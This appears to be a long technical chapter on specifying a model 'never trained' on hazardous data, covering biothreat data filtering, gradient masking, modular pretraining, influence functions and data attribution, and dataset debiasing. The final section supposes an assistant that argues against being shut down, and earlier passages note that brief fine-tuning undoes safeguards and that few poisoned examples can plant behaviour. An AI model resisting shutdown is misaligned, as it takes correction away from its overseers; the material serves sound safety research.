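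The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. They scored at chance on questions about biological threats when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on up to 305 million tokens of the removed kind of text. Several hundred steps or fewer usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

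These are real never-trained models, but they differ from the safety team's reference in three ways. The two-keyword filter is much broader than "a method for making viruses more dangerous", so it also removed harmless biology. To keep the number of tokens the same, O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text, whereas the team asked for unused web pages. The models also had no formal training on example conversations, which the team's specification includes.

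Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens (words and word pieces) instead of whole documents. They tried to prevent models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while still letting them learn biology. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version of the method, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder. In the other, the model could still read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them.

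An unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 as much computation to predict medical text as badly as the largest model trained with tokens replaced. The fraction was about 1/30 when documents were removed instead. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

A model trained on articles full of gaps is a different reference from one trained without the articles, because it learns from the rest of each page. That may be an advantage if the team wants the reference to keep ordinary science. The version that leaves medical tokens readable is harder to call "never trained" on the medical data, because the model can still learn to use those tokens to predict the harmless words that follow.

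The reference also depends on how the data to be removed is defined. The protein study trained models without proteins from viruses that infect humans, from all viruses that infect eukaryotes, or from any virus. A fourth version also left out close relatives of viral proteins found in other organisms. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, leaving out all viral proteins hurt predictions mainly for one family, the retroviruses. Predictions of how mutations affect proteins hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. Under a specification requiring this model to behave "as if never trained on viruses", its performance on that task would therefore have to change very little for influenza. Even where filtering worked, fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 or less.

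### What a filter misses and what it removes by mistake

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues catches 98% of hazardous documents (its recall) and that 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous (its precision).

Suppose the company's corpus has 100 million documents, of which 10,000 meet the team's definition of hazardous. If the filter's 98% recall and 44% precision hold for this corpus, it catches 9,800 hazardous documents and misses 200. It removes about 22,300 documents in total (9,800 / 0.44), of which about 12,500 are harmless, a small loss from 100 million.

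However, precision depends on how common hazardous documents are. Suppose the 44% came from a test set in which one document in ten was hazardous. Out of 1,000 test documents, the filter would catch 98 of the 100 hazardous ones and wrongly flag about 125 of the 900 harmless ones, or 13.9%. If it made mistakes at the same rate on the company's corpus, it would remove nearly 14 million harmless documents to catch the same 9,800. The resulting model would be trained without about a seventh of the corpus, probably including most of its biology. To find out which case applies, the team must measure the error rate on harmless documents drawn from its own corpus.

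The 200 missed documents may also matter. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. Even a small share of Spanish left in the data made the models noticeably better at it. Similarly, when Rathi and Radford deliberately added labelling errors, the first few weakened the filter most. They could compensate by removing more text and training larger models, but this also made the models worse at everything else.

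In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how small amounts of unwanted data affect image generators. They trained the same model on about 8 million images, varying the share of unsafe ones, such as violent or sexual images, and gave it 10,000 prompts, most meant to elicit unsafe pictures.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
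| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The first 1.2% accounts for about two fifths of the whole increase. Retraining with a second seed gave rates within 0.4 points of the originals at 0%, 1.2% and 9.6%, so retraining noise is unlikely to explain the differences.

Friedrich and colleagues also found that the share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when mixed into 8 million images and 26.2% in 1 million. By this measure, 200 documents in 100 million should hardly matter. But Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Both results may be right, because text written to plant a specific behaviour differs from ordinary unsafe images. The team should therefore worry more about overlooking one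 complete set of instructions than about overlooking 200 vague news reports.

With no unsafe images in the training data, 16.6% of the model's output was still unsafe. When Friedrich and colleagues required four classifiers to agree that an image was safe, they discarded another 14.7% of the data, and unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. They conclude that the model can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture. Their training images came from other image generators, so traces of unsafe data may have survived in them. But a model trained on filtered real photographs produced more unsafe images, at 23.1%. The choice of safe training images therefore affected unsafe output more than whether 1.2% of the training set was unsafe.

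Removing more data to be safe can also make the model worse at subjects the specification may have meant to keep. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using a weak filter that removed only biology and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They then trained each model on biology until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model did. This took 325 steps after the weak filter and 350 after the strict one. The strict filter therefore added only 25 steps, and it made the model worse at the three other subjects.

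### Training the unwanted knowledge into a removable part

If filters always miss some of the unwanted data, a developer can instead keep that data and control where the network stores what it learns from it. Shilov and colleagues do this with selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of each layer for biology. Text labelled as biology can change only that part. They switch that part off during training on text known to be about something else, so the model learns to work without it. Unlabelled text can change the whole network. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

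The method tolerates missing labels because, once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled biology text also mostly changes that part. In the bilingual experiment, one model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved part was deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

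In the Wikipedia experiment, the masked model took 350 steps to relearn biology, the same as the strictly filtered model. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method meant to remove knowledge after training, took only 50. The masked model was also worse at predicting biology than either filtered model, so it doesn't reproduce either one. Masking slowed learning of general subjects by about 6%.

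Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a removable module for each of four subjects, including virology. Switching modules on or off gives several versions of a model from a single training run, whereas filtering would need five runs to produce the five versions they tested. They compared these versions with models they had trained on filtered data and found the two close at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although they trained only one model of each kind at the largest sizes.

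They expressed each result as the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model would need to predict a subject equally well, so a lower score is better for a subject the developer wants to remove. When half the training data had no labels, filtering scored 0.85 on the removed subjects and the modules scored 0.60. A filtered model learns from every document the filter misses, so filtering is a good standard only when the labels are good.

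A modular model could give the safety team a stand-in for the reference without a second training run. The versions with and without the virology module come from the same run, so differences between runs don't obscure the comparison. But the company has to build in the modules before training, so this won't work for an assistant it already has. Switching off a module also only alters a trained model, and the team would need to compare it with models retrained without the virology data to know whether it answers as the reference would.

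In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) aim to keep some of what a model learns from forbidden data, which a never-trained model would lack. For example, they want an image generator to keep what photographs of guns teach it about light, shadow and texture. In a small demonstration, they treated the handwritten digits 5 to 9 as forbidden and included thick strokes only in those digits in the training data. After they removed the forbidden branch of the network, the model could draw thick versions of 0 to 4, which it had never seen, and did not draw 5 to 9.

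They then trained three models on about 12 million captioned images, about 38% of which contained something from a list of restricted categories. The last column gives scores on a test of how well a model follows harmless prompts.

| Training | Restricted content when requested | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 56.42% | 84.21 |
| Safe images only | 5.87% | 79.30 |
| All images, restricted branch removed | 13.29% | 82.31 |

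The model trained only on safe images is the reference, or as close to it as the labels allow. Its lower score on harmless prompts is part of the specified behaviour. If the developer wants the score of 82.31, it should say so and use a different target.

### Whether small models predict large ones

A team that can't afford to train a full-size reference can train small models with and without the documents and assume that large models would change in the same way. This shows the effect of actually leaving the documents out of training, but only in small models that nobody will use.

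Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that small models can help predict how the choice of training data affects larger ones. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and recorded each model's loss on six tests. The losses of models with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less computation. On some tests this held even when the small models answered no better than chance, because their losses still varied with the training data.

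The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were poor guides on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, and on the factual questions of TriviaQA. Even the 57-million-parameter models often failed to predict how the loss on individual SQuAD questions would change. These exceptions matter to the safety team because questions about viruses are probably more like TriviaQA than like tests of everyday common sense. The ten datasets also differed from one another much more than a corpus differs from a copy with a few thousand documents removed.

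The training settings can also change the conclusion. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web dataset, and a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version looked better. Training the small models with a very low learning rate solved much of the problem. The small models' ranking of 23 datasets then had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models. But the researchers tuned the large models separately for each dataset, whereas the safety team's specification keeps the settings fixed. The team also can't tell from a ranking how much the assistant's answers should change.

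In several experiments, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this for language models, as did Roland and colleagues. In the protein study, leaving out viral proteins significantly worsened predictions of how mutations affect them only in models with 650 million parameters or more, so testing only smaller models would have shown no clear effect on that task. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general patterns, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger one also learns what is specific to the subject. In the image models of Friedrich and colleagues, however, tripling the size left the effect of 1.2% unsafe data roughly the same, at 3.4 points compared with 4.

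Some effects may even reverse at larger scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that selecting high-quality text stops helping once models are large enough and train for long enough, and that it is then best not to filter at all. Timing may also differ. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the data contributing most changed in broadly similar ways across six model sizes, but several of these changes came later in the smaller models. A small model at the end of training may therefore be a better guide to a large model partway through training than to a fully trained one.

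The evidence about which examples matter is more encouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that training examples ranked as influential on a model with 1 billion parameters were also effective for changing larger models and models from other families. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* also found that rankings transfer, but those computed on the target model generally worked best. Rankings could transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the other direction, and a source model closer in size to the target was not reliably better.

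These experiments don't settle whether missed documents become more dangerous as models grow. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford think the benefits of filtering could shrink again in very capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. The safety team could test this by training small references at several sizes, some with all the known virus documents removed and others with 200 left in. If the gap between the two widens with size, a filter that seems adequate on small models may let through too much for the assistant.

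## Predicting the reference without retraining

Small references show how small models change when the virus documents are missing, but the safety team wants to know how its large model would change. It could instead start from the trained large model and calculate the effect of leaving out the documents. Influence functions do this with calculus. They are very accurate for simple statistical models, but for neural networks they estimate something other than the result of retraining.

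### Removing an example with calculus

Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Koh and Liang ask how θ would move if one example, z, counted for slightly less. If ε is the weight taken away from z, training minimises

average loss − ε × L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. At ε = 0 nothing has changed, and at ε = 1/n the example has gone completely.

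1. At a minimum, the loss has no slope in any direction. For each ε, the gradient (the vector of slopes) of the average loss must therefore equal ε times the gradient of L(z, θ).
2. Differentiate both sides with respect to ε, at ε = 0. The left side becomes H times the rate at which θ moves. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves. The right side becomes g, the gradient of the loss on z.
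3. Solve for the rate, which is H⁻¹g, and multiply by 1/n to remove the example altogether.

new θ ≈ θ + (1/n) × H⁻¹g

To predict the change in the loss on a test question, multiply this shift by the gradient of that question's loss.

In the toy example, ignoring the noise, the loss for a number x is ½(θ − x)², and the average loss over 2, 4 and 9 is lowest at their mean, θ = 5. At that point, the gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and H is 1. The estimated mean without the 9 is 5 − 4/3 ≈ 3.67, but the true mean is 3.

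The estimate falls short because H still includes the curvature from the 9. Newton's method avoids this if it uses only the retained numbers. It fits a parabola to the loss at the current point and moves to its minimum. At θ = 5, the slopes for 2 and 4 are 3 and 1, which add up to 4, and their curvatures add up to 2. The Newton step is therefore −4/2 = −2, whereas the influence function divides the same 4 by 3. The Newton step gives exactly 3 because this loss is a parabola.

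When k of n numbers are removed from a mean, an influence function predicts only (n − k)/n of the true change. The error is trivial when removing one example in a million, but it can be far larger when the removed examples repeat one another. Suppose 1,000 documents all pull a parameter towards 1, while a penalty as strong as a single document pulls it towards 0. The parameter settles at 0.999. Without the documents it would be 0, but the influence function predicts a fall of only 0.001, because the model already fits every document almost perfectly and their gradients are tiny. The safety team's several thousand documents on one subject may be closer to this case than to a random sample.

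A Newton step on the retained data also gets this case right, but it needs a new Hessian for every forget set, whereas the influence function uses the same Hessian for every example. Even one Hessian is too large to store for a big network, since a billion parameters would give it 10¹⁸ entries. Koh and Liang therefore never form the Hessian and compute only its products with particular vectors.

They tested their estimates on logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single minimum, trained to read handwritten digits. For each of the 500 most influential images, the predicted change in loss closely matched the change after retraining without that image. They also tested a small neural network, but compared those predictions with models that had continued training from the original weights, which are easier to predict than models retrained from scratch.

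### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that training reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and H has no inverse. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, the formula is then undefined. Developers also tend to stop training early, which leaves a slope at the final weights, so step 1 no longer holds.

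The usual fix is to replace H with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative curvature, and to add a small amount of curvature, λ, in every direction, which is known as damping. The formula then always gives an answer, but the original derivation no longer justifies it.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between the influence-function estimate and the result of retraining without one example into five parts.

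1. The formula describes a model adjusting from its current weights, while retraining starts afresh and may end at a different minimum.
2. Damping penalises large moves away from the current weights.
3. If the original model had not finished training, part of the change after retraining comes from training for longer.
4. The formula extends a straight line along what is really a curve.
5. Software only approximates H⁻¹.

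The first three parts accounted for most of the gap on every task. The other two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. The calculation itself was therefore fairly accurate, but it was approximating a different quantity, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function. It is the θ that minimises

average D(new outputs, old outputs) − ε × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × (distance from the old weights)²

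The Bregman divergence D measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. For the usual losses, keeping D small amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the true labels. The whole expression therefore describes an edit that makes the original model worse on z while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible.

Suppose training in the toy example had stopped early at 6. Finishing the training without the 9 would lower the value to 3, but finishing it with the 9 included would also lower it, to 5. The proximal Bregman response leaves out the effect of finishing the training, and with no damping it moves from 6 to 4.5.

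Bae and colleagues trained five image classifiers on handwritten digits and removed 20 random images from each one's training data, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three measured effects on test loss. A value of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Network | Retrained from the start | Continued from the original weights | Proximal Bregman response |
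|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues argue that the response function is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, and sometimes better than retraining because it ignores the effect of extra training. This is fair for cleaning a dataset, but the response function is the wrong target for a specification that refers to a model trained from scratch without the data.

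Grosse and colleagues used the repaired formula on their 52-billion-parameter model, so the high score of the passage about Hal is evidence of how the finished model would respond to a small edit. It is much weaker evidence about a model that had never trained on that passage. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) tests predictions for groups of examples against the proximal Bregman response instead of retraining. A method could pass that test and still predict the never-trained reference badly, especially for large groups. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more examples, and that the gap between starting from the trained model and starting afresh also grew.

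### Predicting the average run

Later methods are designed to predict the result of retraining itself. Some predict the average over many training runs, and others predict the outcome of one particular run.

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, predict the average. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records an output from each, and fits a simple formula that predicts the output from the list of included examples. In the toy example, the three possible pairs have means of 3, 5.5 and 6.5. A linear datamodel fits them perfectly by giving the 2 a weight of 1, the 4 a weight of 2 and the 9 a weight of 4.5. But for all three numbers together it predicts 7.5, when the mean is 5. So a datamodel is most reliable for subsets about as large as those it was fitted to, and fitting it requires paying for many training runs.

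TRAK, a method from 2023, needs far fewer trained models, only a handful. It computes the gradient of every training example in each model, compresses the gradients with random projections, and applies a formula like the influence function to the result. It averages over the models, so its prediction is also an average over training runs.

Researchers usually grade such methods with the linear datamodelling score. They remove random sets of examples, retrain on the rest, and measure the output for a test question. They calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and measured outputs, and average it over many test questions. Because the score depends only on rankings, a method can do well even if it predicts changes ten times too large. A safety team that needs to know the reference's actual refusal rate could not rely on such a method.

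### Predicting one run with its randomness fixed

Unrolled differentiation follows a single run step by step. It tracks r, the rate at which the weights would move if example z counted for less. With learning rate η and batch size B, each training step updates it to

new r = (I − ηH) × old r + (η/B) × g

Here I is the identity matrix, H is the Hessian for the current batch, and the last term appears only when z is in that batch. The first term accounts for how later training dampens or amplifies the effect of earlier steps. The method holds the run's initial weights and data order fixed, but it doesn't assume that there is a single minimum or that training has finished. It is still a linear estimate, so in the toy example it again gives 3.67 for a run trained to convergence.

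*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates this kind of derivative exactly and for all training examples at once. It works backwards from the final model. At each training step, it reloads the saved state and batch, calculates how each example's weight affected the measurement through that step, and passes the remaining gradient back to the step before. Adding up each example's contributions gives its influence on one test question. In practice, this takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

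The predictions were almost perfect for small removals. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped a random 1% of the training images for a photograph classifier, their method scored 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their method scored 0.97 on this model, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Their method also predicted the size of the changes correctly, while TRAK's predictions were off by at least a factor of ten. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, because they predict averages but were tested against a single run.

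Fixing the randomness of training makes such scores possible. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into the error in predicting the average outcome and the variance between training runs. No prediction method can reduce the variance, because it comes from the randomness of training, but it is zero when every source of randomness is fixed. To remove an example, they set its weight to zero and leave every batch otherwise unchanged. This keeps the training order the same, whereas removing data usually reshuffles it even with the same seed. Training without the example would therefore produce one specific model.

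A company would rarely get this exact model from ordinary retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom note that repeating the calculation for many seeds and averaging the results would also predict the average run, whereas a method that predicts only averages can't be adapted to predict a particular run.

Their method requires training to be "smooth", meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Summers and Dinneen found that the smallest possible change to one parameter causes almost as much variation as a new seed, which suggests why a derivative might be useless in an ordinary run. Researchers have found smooth variants of several procedures, but this can take work. Another option is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, which ignores the influence of everything it trained on before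 then. The safety team would therefore have had to plan for this requirement before training its assistant.

The computation also grows with the number of questions, because each one needs its own backward pass. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reduces the number of passes. One pass can measure any weighted sum of questions, so the method chooses a few useful sums and estimates the individual influences from them. The paper tests this on a photograph classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. A team that only wants the average loss over its thousand questions could get it from a single pass. It would need a smooth quantity, such as the loss on a refusal, because a count of refusals has no useful derivative.

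The predictions also became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to a fifth of the training set. They chose all of it at random. The effect of removing thousands of documents on a single subject could be harder to predict, even if they made up less than 1% of the data, because a linear estimate can miss almost all the effect of examples that repeat one another.

### Predicting the whole distribution

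The specification for the safety team's assistant gives probabilities across runs, so neither an average nor a single run is quite enough. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define influence for a distribution directly. They choose a measurement, such as the model's loss on a question. Its distribution over training runs with all the data is P, and its distribution without example z is Q. The distributional influence of z is then

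Δ(P, Q)

where Δ is any chosen measure of difference. With the difference in means as Δ, this is the usual average influence. Δ can also be the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far results would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The 9 in the toy example shifts the centre by 2 and leaves the spread alone, so its Wasserstein distance is also 2.

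These choices can identify different examples as important. Suppose a procedure is trained on the numbers 1, 5 and 9 and returns one of them at random. Removing the 5 would leave the average result at 5 but raise the standard deviation from about 3.3 to 4. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case when they trained networks to fit a curve through a set of points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs, and this second point was more influential by Wasserstein distance.

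They then used influence functions to find handwritten digits whose removal should make the runs agree more closely without moving the average much, and retraining confirmed the prediction. On two tasks, they also retrained without random groups of examples and ranked the groups by how much removing them changed the mean and the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their members on one task and 11% on the other, about what chance would give. A team that looks only at averages could therefore overlook documents that make a dangerous answer more common in a few runs and rarer in the rest.

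To predict Q without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on all the data and shift each by its estimated response to losing z. In the toy example, each result moves down by 1.33, which gives a distribution with the right spread centred on 3.67. The company's 4 becomes 2.67, whereas retraining without the 9 and with the same noise would have given 2. A company with one large model gets only one such approximate draw, which can't show the spread.

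Mlodozeniec and colleagues also justify influence functions in a new way. They prove that if training runs for long enough with a shrinking learning rate and settles at a local minimum, the unrolled response converges to the influence function, apart from a component along directions where the loss is flat. The proof doesn't require the loss to have only one minimum. In their experiments, the flat component hardly mattered. However, of the methods they tested on predicting changes in variance, only unrolled differentiation did well.

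The results of Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest another explanation for the low correlations that Bae and colleagues found. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so a single retraining mostly reflects noise. They tested this with networks of about 34,000 weights that predict the strength of concrete, comparing the predictions of unrolled differentiation with models retrained with one example removed. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs and rose as they averaged over more seeds, but it approached 90% only with hundreds of seeds for each removed example. The full and retrained models used independent seeds, so matching the randomness wasn't necessary.

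Bae and colleagues retrained only once per removed image, so noise may explain much of the near-zero correlation they found between the formula's predictions and the results of retraining. Their account of the formula could still be right, since the proximal Bregman response and the average effect of retraining may often rank examples similarly. On present evidence, these methods can predict the average effect of a single example in a tiny network, but one retrained model can't be relied on to confirm the prediction.

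### Correcting scores for noise

Retraining noise also lowers the scores that researchers use to compare methods. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out by how much. Let v be the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between the average outputs of different subsets. If researchers average R runs for each subset, then

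observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + v/R)

The formula holds exactly for ordinary correlation, and Vary and colleagues converted the result to rank correlation. They estimated v by training thousands of models on random halves of three datasets. The last two columns apply the formula to a method whose true correlation is 0.5.

| Dataset and model | v | Observed with one seed | Observed with five seeds |
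|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs), ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| QNLI (matching questions to answers), BERT | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia text), GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

On CIFAR-10, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one seed and 0.77 with five, so comparing raw scores across datasets can be misleading. Much of the difference in noise is probably because the photograph classifiers were trained from random weights, while BERT and GPT-2 started from fixed pretrained weights.

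To correct a score, Vary and colleagues train at least two models on each subset. They estimate the noise from the differences between models trained on the same subset, then subtract it from the variance between subsets before calculating the correlation. With two seeds per subset, they could reproduce the usual five-seed score as accurately as before with two to five times fewer retrainings.

Some low scores are not mainly due to noise. On WikiText-2, the version of influence functions that Grosse and colleagues used, averaged over ten models, scored 0.46 with five seeds. Correcting for noise would raise that only to about 0.48, so most of the remaining error must come from the predictions themselves.

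The ratios also apply only to removing half the data. If the effects of examples simply added up, removing a random 1% would produce about 25 times less variance between subsets, with the same noise. On CIFAR-10, v would be about 87. A perfect prediction of the average would score about 0.11 with one seed, and raising that score to 0.9 would take around 370 seeds. Small removals should therefore require hundreds of seeds, as in the concrete experiment.

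### Single examples in a language model

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on a language model. Its method is a form of influence function for large datasets that stores a compressed gradient for each training example, so it can score new questions without going through the training data again.

They took 1,024 passages from Wikipedia and chose 50 at random before calculating any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) once on all the passages and once without each of the 50 chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 runs. To reduce noise in the comparison, they gave every run with the same seed the same initial weights and the same batches, apart from the missing passage. They then averaged the measured effects over the seeds.

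Across 487 test passages, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.397. LoGRA, an earlier method that stores larger gradients, scored 0.365. The 95% intervals (0.385 to 0.408 and 0.353 to 0.377) don't overlap, but they account only for the choice of test passages, and another 50 training passages might have given somewhat different results. A correlation of 0.4 is useful for finding passages worth investigating, but too low to judge reliably whether a particular passage mattered. Noise that remained after 50 seeds may have lowered the correlation.

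Li and colleagues also removed groups of passages from a larger training set of about 233,000. For each of ten test passages, they removed either the training passages their method ranked most helpful or those it ranked least helpful, then retrained with three seeds. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing the most helpful 1% raised perplexity by 2.9 on average, and removing the least helpful 1% lowered it by 0.7. When they removed a quarter of the data, the rise was 13.1 and the fall was 4.2. Models trained on fewer passages also took fewer steps, so these figures don't measure the effect of the data alone. But fewer steps can hardly explain why predictions improved without the least helpful passages, so the rankings must contain some real information about the effect of removing groups.

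Repeatedly retraining models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters would have taken too much compute. Li and colleagues instead trained each finished model for one more step on the examples ranked highest for a question, and checked whether the target answer became more likely. It did, and the increase was larger than with the examples LoGRA chose. This test measures the effect of training on an example once more, which may differ from the effect of never having trained on it.

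### Which counterfactuals researchers can predict

The table lists the best evidence from actual retraining for each kind of removal.

| Data removed | Prediction | Model | Correlation with retraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | One run with fixed randomness | 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Random half | Average over five runs | 124 million parameters, fine-tuned | 0.46 | Vary and colleagues |
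| One example | Average over 50 runs | 124 million parameters | 0.40 | Li and colleagues |
| One example | Average over hundreds of runs | About 34,000 parameters | Nearly 0.9 | Mlodozeniec and colleagues |

A company could therefore predict how a fine-tuning run would have gone without a small random part of its data, if it designed the run in advance to be smooth and repeatable. For averages over runs, current methods can rank groups of examples by their effect with moderate accuracy in models of around 100 million parameters, but their estimates of the effect's size are often far off. Reliable predictions for single examples exist only for networks small enough to retrain thousands of times.

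None of these experiments covers the safety team's case. The team wants to predict the probabilities of particular answers after thousands of related documents are removed from a large model's pretraining and the model goes through two more stages of training. No method has passed a retraining test of that kind. The team can still use influence scores to choose which documents to investigate first, then train small models with and without those documents to check the effect. Low scores don't mean the documents are harmless, because documents that repeat one another can all score close to zero.

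## Removing the data behind bias and misaligned behaviour

Suppose the safety team notices that its assistant argues against being shut down, or gives women worse career advice than men. Unlike with the virus documents, the team has no list of the documents that caused these behaviours. It can still ask for the behaviour of a model never trained on the data responsible, but it has to find that data first. The usual method has five steps.

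1. Define the behaviour as a number that someone can compute from the model's answers, such as the share that give harmful advice.
2. Estimate how much each training example influences that number, and rank the examples.
3. Remove the group at the top of the ranking.
4. Retrain without that group several times, with different seeds.
5. Retrain as many times without a random group of the same size, and compare.

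The random group matters because training on less data can change a model's behaviour whatever the data contain. The team should also try a filter that needs less compute, such as a classifier that flags harmful text. If removing the flagged examples works just as well, there was no need to compute the influence estimates.

This method selects the forget set by its effect on a score, so a lower score after retraining shows that the ranking worked. It does not show that the removed examples were false or harmful in themselves.

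### Three meanings of "a model without the bias"

Suppose a company trained a hiring model on 1,000 past applications. Employers had hired 300 of the 500 men and 100 of the 500 women. A review then finds that 150 of the women were qualified but rejected because of their sex. The company could compare its model with one trained on any of three datasets.

- **The data without the unjust rejections.** Leaving out those 150 applications raises the share of women hired from 20% to 29% (100 of 350).
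- **Rebalanced data.** The company could discard rejected women at random until both sexes have the same hiring rate, 60%. It would keep only 67 of the 400 rejections, and some of the unjust ones would probably be among them.
- **Data from a world without the discrimination.** If employers had hired the 150 women and nothing else had changed, the rate would be 50%. But discrimination probably also affected who applied and how much experience they had, so the true figure is unknown.

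The company can build the first two datasets from its records, but not the third. A specification written as "the model we would have had without sexism" could mean any of the three.

In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) removed the training examples that caused the bias and compared the results with rebalancing. One of their classifiers labelled people in photographs as young or old. It had trained on 40,000 photographs of young women and old men, but only 10,000 of old women and young men, so it could use sex as a clue to age. Its accuracy on the group it handled worst, called worst-group accuracy, was 56.7%.

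They used TRAK, the attribution method described earlier, to estimate how much each training photograph helped or hurt the classifier on each group. They then gave each photograph a single score:

score = sum over groups of (weight of group × estimated effect on group)

Each group's weight is proportional to e raised to the classifier's average loss on that group, so groups with higher loss count for more. With two groups whose losses are 1 and 0.2, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. A photograph with an effect of −3 on the first group and +2 on the second scores about −1.45. Jain and colleagues removed every photograph with a negative score and retrained the classifier.

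The table shows worst-group accuracy on four tasks. The last two columns show results for two forms of rebalancing, one that discards examples until the groups are equal in size and one that draws equally from each group during training.

| Task | All data | D3M | Discarding | Equal draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from a face | 56.7% | 75.6% | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| Blond hair from a face | 45.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
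| Land bird or water bird | 57.9% | 87.2% | 85.5% | 81.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 67.2% | 76.0% | 67.8% | 68.4% |

On the age task, removing about 10,000 photographs with D3M was enough (the paper also gives the number as about 12,500), whereas equalising the group sizes means discarding 30,000. D3M also did better than removing the same number at random.

D3M's improvements of 9 to 44 points over training on all the data are probably too large to be retraining noise. It performs the same as drawing equally from each group on the age task and 1.6 points better on the hair task, but the table does not include the spread between runs. Its clearer advantage is practical, since it requires group labels only for a small validation set, while rebalancing requires them for every training example.

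Many of the photographs that lowered accuracy most were mislabelled; for example, platinum blond hair was recorded as grey. Correcting the labels would give another reference, as with the cat labelled "chair".

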